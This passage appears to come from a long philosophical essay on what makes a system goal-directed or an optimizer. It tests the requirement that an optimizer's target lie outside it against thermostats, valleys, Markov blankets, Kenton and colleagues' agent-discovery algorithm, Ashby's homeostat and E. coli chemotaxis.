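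Taken literally, the definition fits both the ball and the gunner. In the model from the previous section, the slope moves the ball half of the remaining distance to the bottom at each step. A push that displaces the ball one unit to the right therefore leads to a movement of half a unit to the left, and a push to the left leads to the opposite movement. The push is the earlier variable that affects both the displacement and the movement that corrects it. Matching pairs bring the ball closer to the bottom, while a mismatched pair, such as a ball one unit to the right moving half a unit further right, would leave it one and a half units away.

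The thermostat and the valley differed in the same way. A gunner in fog may misjudge and aim 400 metres ahead of a fast aircraft, but the slope can't push the ball the wrong way, because the force on the ball is hardly separate from its displacement. Sommerhoff therefore required the variables in a directive correlation to be independent, and Ernest Nagel adopted this condition from him.

### Nagel's condition

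Nagel tried to repair the view that a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is plastic and persistent. Plastic behaviour can reach the same state along different paths or from different starting points. Persistent behaviour adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that could prevent that state. His example was the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water from the blood, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood.

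Plasticity and persistence are close to what Flint would later require of an optimizing system, and they include the same unwanted cases. Nagel saw that nearly every process that returns to equilibrium would count as goal-directed, which would make the term useless. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, adds that a broken system would acquire the wrong goal. A thermostat with a broken heater lets the room settle at the outdoor temperature, whatever the room's starting temperature. If settling at a temperature were enough to make it the goal, the thermostat's goal would now be the outdoor temperature.

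Nagel therefore added that the variables controlling the behaviour must be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A pendulum fails this condition. If its bob weighs 10 newtons and hangs at 30 degrees from the vertical, the laws of mechanics fix the force pulling it back along its arc at 5 newtons. In the blood system, no law of nature links the rate at which the kidneys work to the rate at which the muscles work.

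Bedau's main criticism is that Nagel never settled which variables have to be independent. If any two will do, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because the air temperature changes the band's length and doesn't depend on gravity. If two independent forces must restore the system, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still counts. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other.

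The remaining possibility is that the disturbance must be independent of the response. Andrew Woodfield objected that this requirement would exclude the systems Nagel wanted to include. In a healthy mammal, the amount of water it has drunk determines what its kidneys do, and the mammal would be ill if it didn't.

Nagel discounted any dependence that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. With the governor detached, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two are linked only because an engineer connected them.

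Bedau replied that the same is true of a marble in a bowl. If the bowl shatters, nothing pushes a displaced marble back, so the balance between disturbance and response depends on how the system is built, as it does in the steam engine.

This objection defeats Nagel's wording, but the cases still differ. Detaching the governor leaves both parts working. The engine still turns, the arms can still swing, and one can move the arms by hand and see what happens to the steam. Shattering the bowl removes the thing that pushed the marble. The bowl has no link that one could cut so that it still pushed the marble but the push no longer depended on the marble's position. Requiring such a link would go beyond anything Nagel wrote, but it would keep his examples and exclude Bedau's. It also agrees with the earlier test of the match under the thermostat's sensor.

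### Does independence do the work of distance?

Robert Van Gulick suggested that the causal connection between a disturbance and the system's response must not be simple and direct. A slope acts on a ball immediately, while a missile's correction passes through a detector, a computer and a set of fins. Van Gulick wanted these intermediate steps between the disturbance and the response, rather than between the optimizer and its target as Wentworth does.

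Bedau tried to refute this with an elaborate pendulum. It hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature, which determines the length of the band. The causes of the pendulum's motion are complex and remote, but it still has no goal.

The example doesn't quite test the proposal. The waterfall and the traffic affect the pendulum, but neither responds to the bob's position. When the bob swings left, the magnet pulls it back as directly as before. Putting the remote machinery between the disturbance and the response would require something like a camera that tracks the bob and a computer that adjusts the magnet. Many people would say that such a pendulum, or at least its controller, has a goal. The length of the chain matters less than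 whether it carries information about the disturbance.

The table compares the requirement that the target lie outside the optimizer with the condition suggested above, that one can cut the link between disturbance and response without stopping either side from working.

| System | Is the target outside it? | Is there a link to cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | No |
| Valley with a ball in it | Yes | No |
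| Black hole gathering stars | Yes, until they fall in | No |
| Thermostat heating a room | Yes | Yes |
| Cow keeping its blood warm | No | Yes |
| Flint's square-root program | No | Yes |

In the program, the link is the step that calculates the slope at the current estimate. If someone replaced that step with one that returned random numbers, the program would still subtract them. The square-root program therefore meets the condition, although it would fail a requirement of learning. The valley and the black hole fail the condition, even though they meet the external-target requirement. In these cases, the condition distinguishes optimizers from other systems better than distance does.

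A drawback of this test is that we must decide what belongs to a system's structure and what belongs to the laws of nature. Nagel defended that distinction, but it isn't always obvious. In a simulated valley, a line of code calculates the force on a ball from its position, and a programmer could easily cut that link. So the simulated ball would pass the test and a real one would fail, even though both move in the same way.

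### Whether anything benefits

Bedau went further. He thought that no condition on a system's causal structure would separate pendulums from woodpeckers, because the difference depends on value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble coming to rest in a bowl need not be good for anything.

To test this, he imagined making the marble useful without changing how it moves. An animal might have a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, or people might use one to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble now has a function, and its movements contribute to somebody's goal. This holds whether the beneficiary contains the system, as the animal does, or is outside it, as the people are, so again the goal's location makes no difference.

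Value explains why the broken thermostat isn't aiming at the temperature outdoors, since nobody wanted that. Value may be necessary for a purpose, but it is less convincing as a condition on everything that steers. If a fault launches a homing torpedo in peacetime, the torpedo still turns to follow a ship, though hitting it would benefit nobody. Bedau allows in a note that it may be enough for somebody to have intended or believed the system to be of value, which would cover the torpedo. That weaker condition wouldn't cover a similar device that came together by accident, yet a captain being followed by one would have good reason to treat it as aimed at the ship.

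### Direction from outside

In a theory he first set out in 2012, the biologist Daniel McShea describes a goal-directed thing as a small entity inside a larger structure, or field, that guides it without determining its every movement. A bacterium swimming towards food, for example, moves in a gradient of dissolved chemicals that extends far beyond it. Because the gradient is present at many starting points, the bacterium can find the food from any of them (plasticity), and because the gradient is still there when the bacterium strays, it can get back on course (persistence). McShea thus explains both abilities by the size of the field. A torpedo that follows the noise of a ship is likewise guided by a field of sound.

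This theory places the source of direction outside the thing directed, but doesn't specify where the goal is. Wentworth traces influence outwards from the optimizer to a distant target, whereas McShea traces it inwards from the field to the thing it directs. McShea's approach makes better sense of the valley that steers a ball. The valley is part of what directs the ball, as the gradient directs the bacterium, so we needn't call the valley an optimizer.

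The theory also covers some cases in which the goal-object is missing. If a ship drops a noisemaker and slips away, the torpedo will follow the noise to a place where there is no ship, because the field guiding it is real. A bacterium may similarly follow a gradient left by food that others have already eaten.

But the ball seems to qualify as goal-directed, because the slope and the gravitational field are much larger than the ball, surround it, and guide it towards the bottom from wherever it starts. McShea can accept this as a very low degree of goal-directedness. He has argued that persistent and plastic behaviour arises when direction by a field is in balance with the entity's freedom to wander under local influences. A bacterium has plenty of this freedom, since it swims under its own power and keeps tumbling into new directions, while a ball on a smooth slope has almost none. If random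 jolts count as freedom, however, shaking the valley would make the ball more purposeful, which can't be right. Freedom therefore has to mean more than noise. It may require the entity to supply its own movement, but that would bring back the 1943 requirement of active behaviour and its difficulty with soaring birds.

McShea developed the theory further with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock. One objection is that direction from outside is hard to reconcile with the common view of agency as a kind of self-control that lets an organism act independently of its surroundings. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) derives a view of agency from the same theory by considering hierarchies within the agent. A larger structure inside an organism can direct smaller parts of it, much as a gradient directs a bacterium. Someone's thirst is inside the person but outside the arm that reaches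 for a glass. On this view, a ball might have a goal in the weakest sense without being an agent, because nothing within it directs its parts.

This account can explain a search for a fountain of youth that doesn't exist, because the wish to find it can direct the search. But it doesn't explain why a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient into poison has made a mistake, since nothing about the gradient makes it one. For Bedau, the mistake would lie in the harm to the bacterium, which depends on the bacterium's interests rather than on the gradient.

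Allowing the fields to be internal also weakens the theory's claim that direction comes from outside. When a thermostat turns on a heater, the signal comes from outside the heater but inside the heating system. Whenever one part of a system controls another, the control is external if we consider only the controlled part. Thirst that moves a person's arm is outside the arm but inside the person, so the theory's claim holds for the arm but not for the whole person.

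## Where does the system end and its surroundings begin?

If an optimizer's target must lie outside it, the ball cannot be an optimizer but the valley that steers it can, even though both are parts of a single physical process. Whether something meets the requirement depends on where we draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and there is often more than one reasonable place to draw it.

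The commenter aysja raised this difficulty with Wentworth by imagining a person who reads a rock's internal state and uses it to decide which buttons to press, where the buttons affect things far away. It seems odd to call the rock and the person together the optimizer, since the person is clearly the one optimizing. But a boundary around the person alone leaves out the rock they rely on, and one around the rock excludes its only means of affecting anything. Wentworth replied that his post wasn't meant to handle that question.

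W. Ross Ashby noticed the same problem decades earlier. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he remarked that a sculptor's chisel can count as part of the organism that shapes the marble or as part of the environment that the sculptor's nervous system has to control. Even the bones in the sculptor's arm can be classified either way. If the sculptor is trying to hold the chisel at a steady angle, whether the target is internal or external therefore depends on how the chisel is classified.

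### Drawing no line

Flint avoided the problem by treating the engine and the object as one system. But he still needs a boundary around that system, because the boundary determines which events are perturbations and which are the system's own behaviour.

Thin air slows a satellite in low orbit, so unless something intervenes, it will end up as wreckage on the ground. If the system consists of the Earth, its air and the satellite, that wreckage is the target. Suppose the satellite also has small rockets that return it to its orbit whenever it drifts. If we count the rockets as part of the system and the air as outside it, the target is the orbit, and drag is a perturbation that the system overcomes. If we instead include the air and leave out the rockets, the target is the ground, and each rocket firing is a perturbation. If we include both, the target depends on how long we watch, because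 the satellite stays in orbit only until its fuel runs out.

Flint can accept that his answer depends on such choices, but anyone who calls a target external needs a reason to prefer one of them.

### Moving the line

Wentworth draws a line between the system and its surroundings, but expects much the same summary to reach distant variables wherever he draws it. We can test this on aysja's example. Suppose the rock is equally likely to be warm or cold, and the person lights a distant lamp whenever the rock is warm. One bit reaches the lamp, and it is the same bit whether we draw the boundary around the rock, the person, or both. The summary doesn't depend on the boundary, so we can't use it to determine which of the three is the optimizer.

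In other cases, moving the boundary changes the answer. Drawing it at a driver's skin or at the car's bodywork made no difference to people in the town ahead. But suppose the driver is also trying to keep the cabin at 20 °C. The cabin is outside the driver's skin but inside the bodywork, so the driver alone is controlling something external, while the car and driver together are only regulating themselves. Hardly anything about the cabin's temperature reaches the town.

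The boundary moved by less than a metre here, but it crossed the target. The summary stays the same as long as the boundary lies between the source of the influence and the variable it steers. We therefore need to know the target before we can tell how far the boundary can move without changing the summary. That is awkward for a theory that was meant to let us infer what a bacterium is trying to do from equations that mention no goals.

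### Markov blankets

Other researchers have tried to find the boundary from statistics alone, using Markov blankets, the screening layers that Wentworth also mentions. Let I be the variables inside, E those outside, and B the layer between them. B screens I and E off from each other if

p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) × p(E | B)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s. In a causal graph, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

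In the earlier graph of a room, arrows run from the switch to the lamp and from both the lamp and the daylight to the brightness. The lamp's Markov blanket therefore contains the switch, the brightness and the daylight. The daylight is included because we can infer from a bright room on a dark day that the lamp is on. Daylight is not part of the lamp's surface, so a Markov blanket need not resemble a physical boundary. The blanket also depends on which variables we include in the graph. If we add the current in the wire between the switch and the lamp, the current replaces the switch in the blanket.

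The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the idea a much larger role in *Life as We Know It* (2013). He divided the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. As part of his free energy principle, he argued that if a system with such a blanket persists, its internal states will appear to infer what is going on outside, and its active states will appear to keep the system within its usual range of conditions.

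A thermostat fits the scheme. Its sensor is the sensory part, the heater switch is the active part, the circuit between them is the inside and the room is the outside. We could instead treat the walls of the house as the blanket, which would put the room on the inside. A tree's bark, leaves and roots could form a blanket, but each of its cells also has a possible blanket of its own. We can even treat the ball's surface as a blanket between its interior and the valley. Friston wanted a theory that applied this widely, but the theory leaves us with many possible boundaries and no way to choose among them.

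*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), by Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, also criticized the mathematics, showing that different papers had defined the blanket in ways that weren't equivalent. A simple example shows how two definitions can disagree. Suppose a bell in a wall either rings or stays silent each second, at random. One second later, a counter on each side of the wall records what the bell did. The counters never affect each other directly, so the bell separates them in the sense that all influence comes through it. But the counters always agree, and the bell's present state gives no information about the earlier state they both recorded. Given the bell's present state, the two sides still share a full bit of information, so the equation above fails.

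Biehl and his co-authors also gave counterexamples to the step Friston had used to connect blankets with inference, though they didn't think this ruled out the general idea. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in the same journal that the criticisms concerned an early formulation, and examined which kinds of coupling between states are compatible with a blanket. Their reply may show that the mathematics holds for some systems, but we then have to check whether a given organism is one of them.

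In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors distinguished "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model that help with calculation, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. They argued that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that such boundaries are real. Maxwell Ramstead questioned the distinction, partly on the view that scientific models are instruments and needn't describe the world literally. That is a reasonable defence of using blankets, but if the boundary belongs to a model, whether a target is outside it also depends on the model, and someone with a different purpose may draw the boundary elsewhere.

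### Predicting one's own future

A boundary could also depend on how well a system predicts its own future. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living individuals without knowing what to expect. The visitors would measure many variables over time, assign some to a system S and the rest to an environment E, and examine what determines the system's next state, S′. The total information splits in two ways:

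I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The first split gives the system credit for everything that its present state predicts, and the second gives that credit to the environment. Four quantities follow:

- A* = I(S′; S), what the system's present state tells us about its next state
- nC = I(S′; E | S), what the environment adds if we already know the system's state
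- A = I(S′; S | E), what the system adds if we already know the environment's state
- NTIC = A* − A, or non-trivial informational closure, which is high when the system carries information about its environment and can therefore predict the environment's effects on it

When nC is zero, the system is informationally closed, but its surroundings can still affect it. For example, we can infer the season from a tree's bare branches in winter, so a calendar adds little to our prediction of how the tree will look next week.

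The table shows the values in bits for some simple systems. The ball is from the earlier model and has settled in a valley whose lowest point is equally likely to be in any of four places.

| System | Environment | A* | A | nC | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock with one of eight equally likely shapes | Room | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp that copies a switch | Switch that moves at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
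| Lamp that a button turns on if off, and off if on | Someone who presses it at random half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Settled ball | Valley | 2.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 2 |

The settled ball's present position shows which of the four places the bottom is in, which is 2 bits, and gives another 0.21 bits about its next position because the effect of the last jolt hasn't yet faded. Also learning where the valley is adds almost nothing, so the ball is closed, even though the valley put it where it is. A room with a thermostat follows the same equation, so the values are the same when the room is the system and the dial is the environment.

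The published version, *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), associates A* with organisms and A with colonies, which persist through continual interaction with their surroundings. By these measures, the rock scores very high as an organism because it preserves everything about itself. The lamp with the button scores high as a colony because we can predict its next state only by combining its present state with what the button does. Krakauer and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two interacting units, where colonial individuality was most apparent when each unit's separate influence was weak and their joint influence was strong.

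Krakauer and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2014. They wrote that individuality in living things also seems to require mechanisms that monitor internal states and correct deviations, and that this helps distinguish them from merely physical things. The requirement excludes the rock, but it isn't one of the four quantities, and it again raises the question of whether a slope "corrects" a ball.

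To find a boundary, we start with a small system and add variables one at a time. Suppose that each second a person picks a position for the switch at random. The switch takes that position one second later, and the lamp copies the switch one second after that.

| What the system includes | A* | nC |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp and switch | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp, switch and person | 2 | 0 |

Adding the switch explains the lamp, but now the person's decisions affect the system from outside. Adding the person brings nC to zero, so this seems a sensible place to stop. But if we also add the rock, A* rises from 2 bits to 5 because a perfectly stable object is perfectly predictable, even though the rock has nothing to do with the lamp.

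Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that A* and A can never fall as the system grows, so neither can set a precise boundary. They would need to add a penalty for size, and the boundary would then depend on the penalty chosen. If the penalty for including the rock is 2 bits, the rock stays in, and if it is 4 bits, the rock is left out.

There are also many boundaries to compare. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is 1,022 for ten variables and over a quadrillion for fifty. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) applies the idea to populations of species. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding any other species makes the prediction worse. The second condition must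 involve a correction for size, since A* alone never falls. The "environment" in this study includes only the rest of the modelled population, not non-living factors such as climate.

None of these quantities is defined in terms of a goal. Even if we could agree on a penalty for size, we could use them to identify which variables are closely related, but not which of them the system is steering.

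### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water through it, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit, by contrast, would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues note that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent.

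Their own example is a mouse choosing between two squares on slippery ice. The mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse will start heading left.

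To describe such changes, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For a thermostat, the ordinary variables are the heater switch, the room's temperature and the occupants' comfort. The switch's mechanism is the rule that connects it to the thermometer reading, and this rule stays the same as the switch turns on and off. The temperature's mechanism specifies how the heater affects the room, and the comfort's mechanism specifies which temperatures the occupants like.

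The first algorithm changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and checks whether the rule for the switch changes in response. We can apply it to a finished thermostat, and then to a thermostat together with its designers, who hear about each change before they build the thermostat. The table assumes that the designers keep their usual rule when changing it would make no difference.

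| Change | Finished thermostat's rule | Designers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | On below 20 °C | On below 20 °C |
| The heater cools the room | On below 20 °C | On above 20 °C |
| The occupants want 16 °C | On below 20 °C | On below 16 °C |
| The occupants want 16 °C, but the switch no longer affects the room | On below 20 °C | On below 20 °C |
| The heater cools the room, but the temperature doesn't affect anyone's comfort | On below 20 °C | On below 20 °C |

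Nothing changes the finished thermostat's rule, so the algorithm finds no agent. When the designers are included, the rule responds both to what the heater does and to what the occupants want. The last two rows of the table show that the designers respond to the occupants' wishes only when the switch can affect the room, so they are using the switch to achieve something. The rows also show that the designers ignore what the heater does once the temperature no longer affects comfort, so the temperature matters to them only as a means to comfort. The second algorithm therefore labels the switch a decision and comfort the utility, and leaves the room's temperature as an ordinary variable.

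Kenton and colleagues accept both results. They consider a thermostat an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it, and they think simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to such processes. For most programs that learn by reinforcement, they likewise consider the training process an agent, but not the trained program, which no longer learns.

This test works better for the ball than distance does. If we install a lift that carries every ball on the left-hand slope back to the top, balls on that slope will still roll down it. The valley won't change shape either, and a black hole won't pull any differently. If leaves in full sun stopped producing sugar, a tree would probably not change how it grows within its lifetime. Over many generations, natural selection might favour trees that grew differently, so a lineage of trees could pass the test even though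 a single tree would probably fail it.

The test also helps with aysja's rock. If we rewire the buttons and tell the person, someone who cares about the distant result will press different buttons, but the rock will stay as it was. If the person is only following a printed list of which button to press for each state of the rock, their presses won't change either, and we should look for whoever wrote the list.

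The algorithm's results depend on which variables we include in the diagram, as Kenton and colleagues say explicitly. If we leave comfort out of the thermostat's diagram, the algorithm labels the room's temperature as the utility, the thing being steered. If we keep comfort but leave out the switch, it labels the temperature as the decision, the means of steering.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the diagram is. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. When the diagram shows the two parts separately, their algorithm for finding agents identifies two. A coarser diagram shows one agent that seeks reward, and the researchers regard both diagrams as accurate.

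The algorithm makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share exactly the same utility, the algorithm treats them as one agent. If one agent's decision affects only another agent's utility, the algorithm can miss the first agent. It also assumes that agents hear about each change and respond optimally, whereas a real animal might fail to notice a change or need years to adapt.

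### Is "outside" relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such dependence on prior choices is unavoidable. They adopt four conditions for agency, taken largely from Xabier Barandiaran and co-authors: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that we can't check any of these conditions without first making a somewhat arbitrary choice. They call a set of four such choices a frame.

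The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what the person is doing with it. A similar question arises for a learning program that processes its observations through a neural network. We can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and some standard quantities, such as the best policy, may depend on which we choose.

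"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that the source of an action is relative to a reference frame, and cites the finding by Kenton and colleagues that modelling a system with different variables can reveal different agents. Goals depend on the frame too. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can count as having that goal, and a rock can count as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle to dismiss such goals, and the choice of principle is part of the frame. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. An ordinary thermostat adapts if we count every change in its output, but not if we require it to respond differently to the same reading.

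Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they neither define a frame formally nor offer a proof. They conclude that the agency of any system is relative, which is stronger than their premises support. Their premise about the source of action is only that, in some cases, two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers. A system that failed the source-of-action condition in every plausible frame would not be an agent in any of them, however much the other three conditions varied.

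The premise about boundaries faces a different objection, which is that moving the boundary may change which system we are describing. A person weighs 70 kilograms alone and 80 with a suitcase, but this doesn't make weight relative, because we have weighed two different things. Similarly, a driver and a driver with a car may be two systems. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries may differ from their other conditions in this way, and reply that their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

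The objection is a good one, because "outside" has a definite meaning once we have said which system we mean. The cabin's temperature, for example, is outside the driver but inside the system made up of the driver and car. But we can often make a system pass or fail the external-target requirement by choosing a different boundary. A thermostat passes if we count only its switch as the system, since the room is then outside it, but fails if we extend the system to the walls of the house. The requirement therefore excludes very little unless something other than the target fixes the boundary.

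The diagrams in *Discovering Agents* offer a weaker sense of "outside" that doesn't depend on where we draw the system's boundary. A decision and the utility it serves are always separate variables, and when the algorithm's assumptions hold, the decision always affects the utility. In this sense, the occupants' comfort is outside the act of switching on the heater, even if we draw the boundary around the whole house. But a cow's blood temperature is also outside the act of shivering in this sense, and every agent that the algorithm correctly identifies has an external target.

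## Do organisms and other self-maintaining systems fail to count?

The external-target requirement excludes a cow that keeps its blood warm in icy air, because the cow is regulating something inside itself. It also excludes most of what organisms do to stay alive, since they keep internal quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar within limits. Yet it admits the valley that steers a ball, which is odd because the requirement was supposed to separate agents from balls.

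When aysja brought up bacteria, which follow chemicals right next to them, Wentworth replied that bacteria mostly optimize their own future state. That target is distant in time, but it is also inside the organism, so his dismissal of a rock that optimizes itself would apply to the bacterium too.

He clearly doesn't want that result. In his AXRP interview, he said he would expect humans to be closer to an ideal agent than *E. coli* is, and both to be much closer than a rock is.

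### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby described the internal kind of target precisely in *Design for a Brain*. He called a variable essential if an animal's survival depends on keeping it within limits, and he counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables there. In his example, a kitten may at first walk almost into a fire or try to sniff the flames, but a grown cat sits where the fire warms it without burning it, and moves closer as the fire dies down. The cat changes its distance from the fire to keep the temperature of its own skin within limits.

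Ashby wanted to know how the kitten could come to behave like the cat if nobody had built the right responses into it. He proposed a mechanism he called ultrastability, which has two feedback loops. The fast loop runs from the animal to its surroundings and back, as when the kitten moves and then sees and feels the fire differently. The slow loop acts only when an essential variable goes outside its limits. It then changes the settings of the fast loop, at random if necessary, until the variable returns. The animal therefore keeps whatever behavior brought the variable back within its limits.

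In the late 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show that this works. It had four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angle of each magnet controlled the current its box sent to the others, and the currents a box received turned its magnet. Each box also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which set how strongly, and in which direction, incoming current acted. Ashby took these values from a table of random numbers. The essential variable was the magnet's angle. If a magnet strayed too far from the centre, its switch moved to another position every few seconds until the magnet came back.

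Four switches with 25 positions each have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Some are stable, meaning that the magnets return to the centre after a push, while in others a small displacement grows until the magnets reach the ends of their ranges. Ashby didn't need to know which combinations were stable, because the machine could try them at random. If one in twenty is stable, it will need twenty attempts on average to find one.

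He tested the machine by reversing one of the connections, so that a current that had pushed a magnet back towards the centre now pushed it further out. The switches stepped until the homeostat found an arrangement that brought the magnets back to the centre. It did the same after he joined two magnets with a rod so that they had to move together. The homeostat can therefore cope with the kind of mistake an electrician makes by wiring a heating system backwards, which an ordinary thermostat can't. It comes much closer than a valley does to meeting Kosoy's learning requirement. But the external-target requirement still excludes it, because all four magnets are parts of the machine.

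The homeostat is a poor model of an animal in other ways. It has no memory, so if you reverse the connection and later restore it, the machine has to search again each time. Random search also becomes hopeless when many parts must be right at once. If twenty parts each have an even chance of being right, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. W. Grey Walter, who built small light-seeking robots, compared the homeostat to a cat or dog by the fireside that stirs only when disturbed and then goes back to sleep.

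Ashby sometimes treated one or more of the boxes as the animal and the rest as its surroundings. If we draw the boundary around one box, the other three magnets are outside it, and the box affects them. But its switch responds only to its own magnet, so the box has no target outside itself. The other magnets can point anywhere, as long as they leave the box's own magnet near the centre.

### Does a future self count as far away?

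The ball's own future is just as far away, so distance in time can't exclude it. The earlier calculation excluded the ball because its starting point has almost no effect on where it ends up.

A well-regulated animal fails in the same way. Suppose a cow's temperature is one degree too high at midnight and the excess halves every hour. By noon the excess is about 0.0002 degrees, too small to detect among the day's other disturbances. If we exclude the ball because its past leaves no trace, we must also exclude the cow's temperature control.

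The setting that the cow returns to is the part that lasts. During a fever an animal defends a higher temperature than usual, so we could say that its present setting steers its future temperature, in the same sense that the valley's present shape steers the ball's future position. If the ball and the valley together make up the system, as they do for Flint, then in this sense the system steers its own distant future.

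Some decisions affect survival permanently, whereas effects on temperature fade. A bacterium that turns away from the last food within reach, for example, may die within an hour. This makes survival seem a more promising case, but a ball that starts near a ridge between two valleys also stays in whichever valley it rolls into.

Wentworth's answer therefore depends more on the word "decision" than on distance. Unlike the ball, the bacterium has a mechanism that would have turned it the other way if it had sensed something else. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it would be just as good if the bacterium's target were close by.

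### One part regulating another

We could also account for organisms by drawing the optimizer's boundary inside them. The part of the cow's brain that triggers shivering is separate from the blood, so blood temperature is outside that part. On this view the cow contains an optimizer with an external target, even if the cow as a whole isn't one.

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) mentions the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood glucose and automatically delivers insulin. Its target is in the person's blood, outside the device. A healthy pancreas does much the same job from inside the body. It would be strange if controlling glucose counted as optimization only after a machine had replaced a failed pancreas.

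But aysja asked about a whole bacterium, and this answer covers only its parts. The parts of an organism also depend on one another. If the cow's blood becomes much too hot or too cold, the brain region that regulates its temperature stops working, so the region also preserves itself by keeping the temperature in range. An artificial pancreas doesn't depend on what it regulates in this way, because it runs on a battery and would keep working at any glucose level.

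Some organisms have no obvious regulator to draw the boundary around. Flint couldn't divide a tree into an engine and an object. A bacterium is easier to divide when it swims than when it grows. It swims using separate sensors and motors, but when it grows, its enzymes make the membrane and the membrane holds the enzymes together, so neither controls the other.

### What *E. coli* knows about its surroundings

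A more natural defence of the requirement is that organisms can't stay alive by internal adjustment alone, because they have to find food outside themselves. So an organism whose final target is internal would also have external targets, as means to that one.

*E. coli* is a good test because biologists have measured how it looks for food. It is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends reliably before random jostling turns it round. It swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles and swims off in a random direction. The bacterium tends to delay the next tumble if the concentration of an attractive chemical has been rising, so its runs up the gradient are longer on average than its runs down. Its receptors adapt to a steady concentration, however high, so it responds to changes in concentration. Wentworth says that if you drop a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria,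 they all converge on it fairly quickly.

*E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) measured how much information the cells use to do this. In a fixed gradient, the changes that a cell senses come from its own swimming, so what it senses and how it moves are correlated even if it doesn't respond to the chemical. The researchers therefore counted only the information that flows from the chemical signal into the cell. They tracked free-swimming cells to find out what signals they would meet. They held other cells still, raised and lowered the concentration around them in steps of 10 per cent, and used fluorescent proteins to follow the enzymes that pass the signal from the receptors towards the motors. They measured this response in 442 cells, and the enzymes' random fluctuations in 262.

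The information rate was 0.22 g² bits per second, where g is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. That gives 0.002 bits per second in the shallowest gradient tested (g = 0.1) and 0.035 in the steepest (g = 0.4). A cell would need about 1 bit per second to be sure, before each tumble, whether it was moving up or down the gradient. At 0.01 bits per second, collecting one bit takes 100 seconds.

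Mattingly and colleagues also derived a limit on how fast a cell can climb with a given amount of information:

v ÷ v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 × I ÷ 12D)

Here v is the climbing speed, v₀ the swimming speed, I the information rate in bits per second and D a measure of how quickly jostling turns the cell. F depends on how the cell divides its time between running and tumbling, and was 0.53 for a typical cell. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough for a cell to climb at about 6 per cent of its swimming speed. Real cells climbed at 66 ± 5 per cent of the greatest speed their information allowed. In the steepest gradient they climbed at about 1.7 micrometres per second, or a millimetre in about ten minutes.

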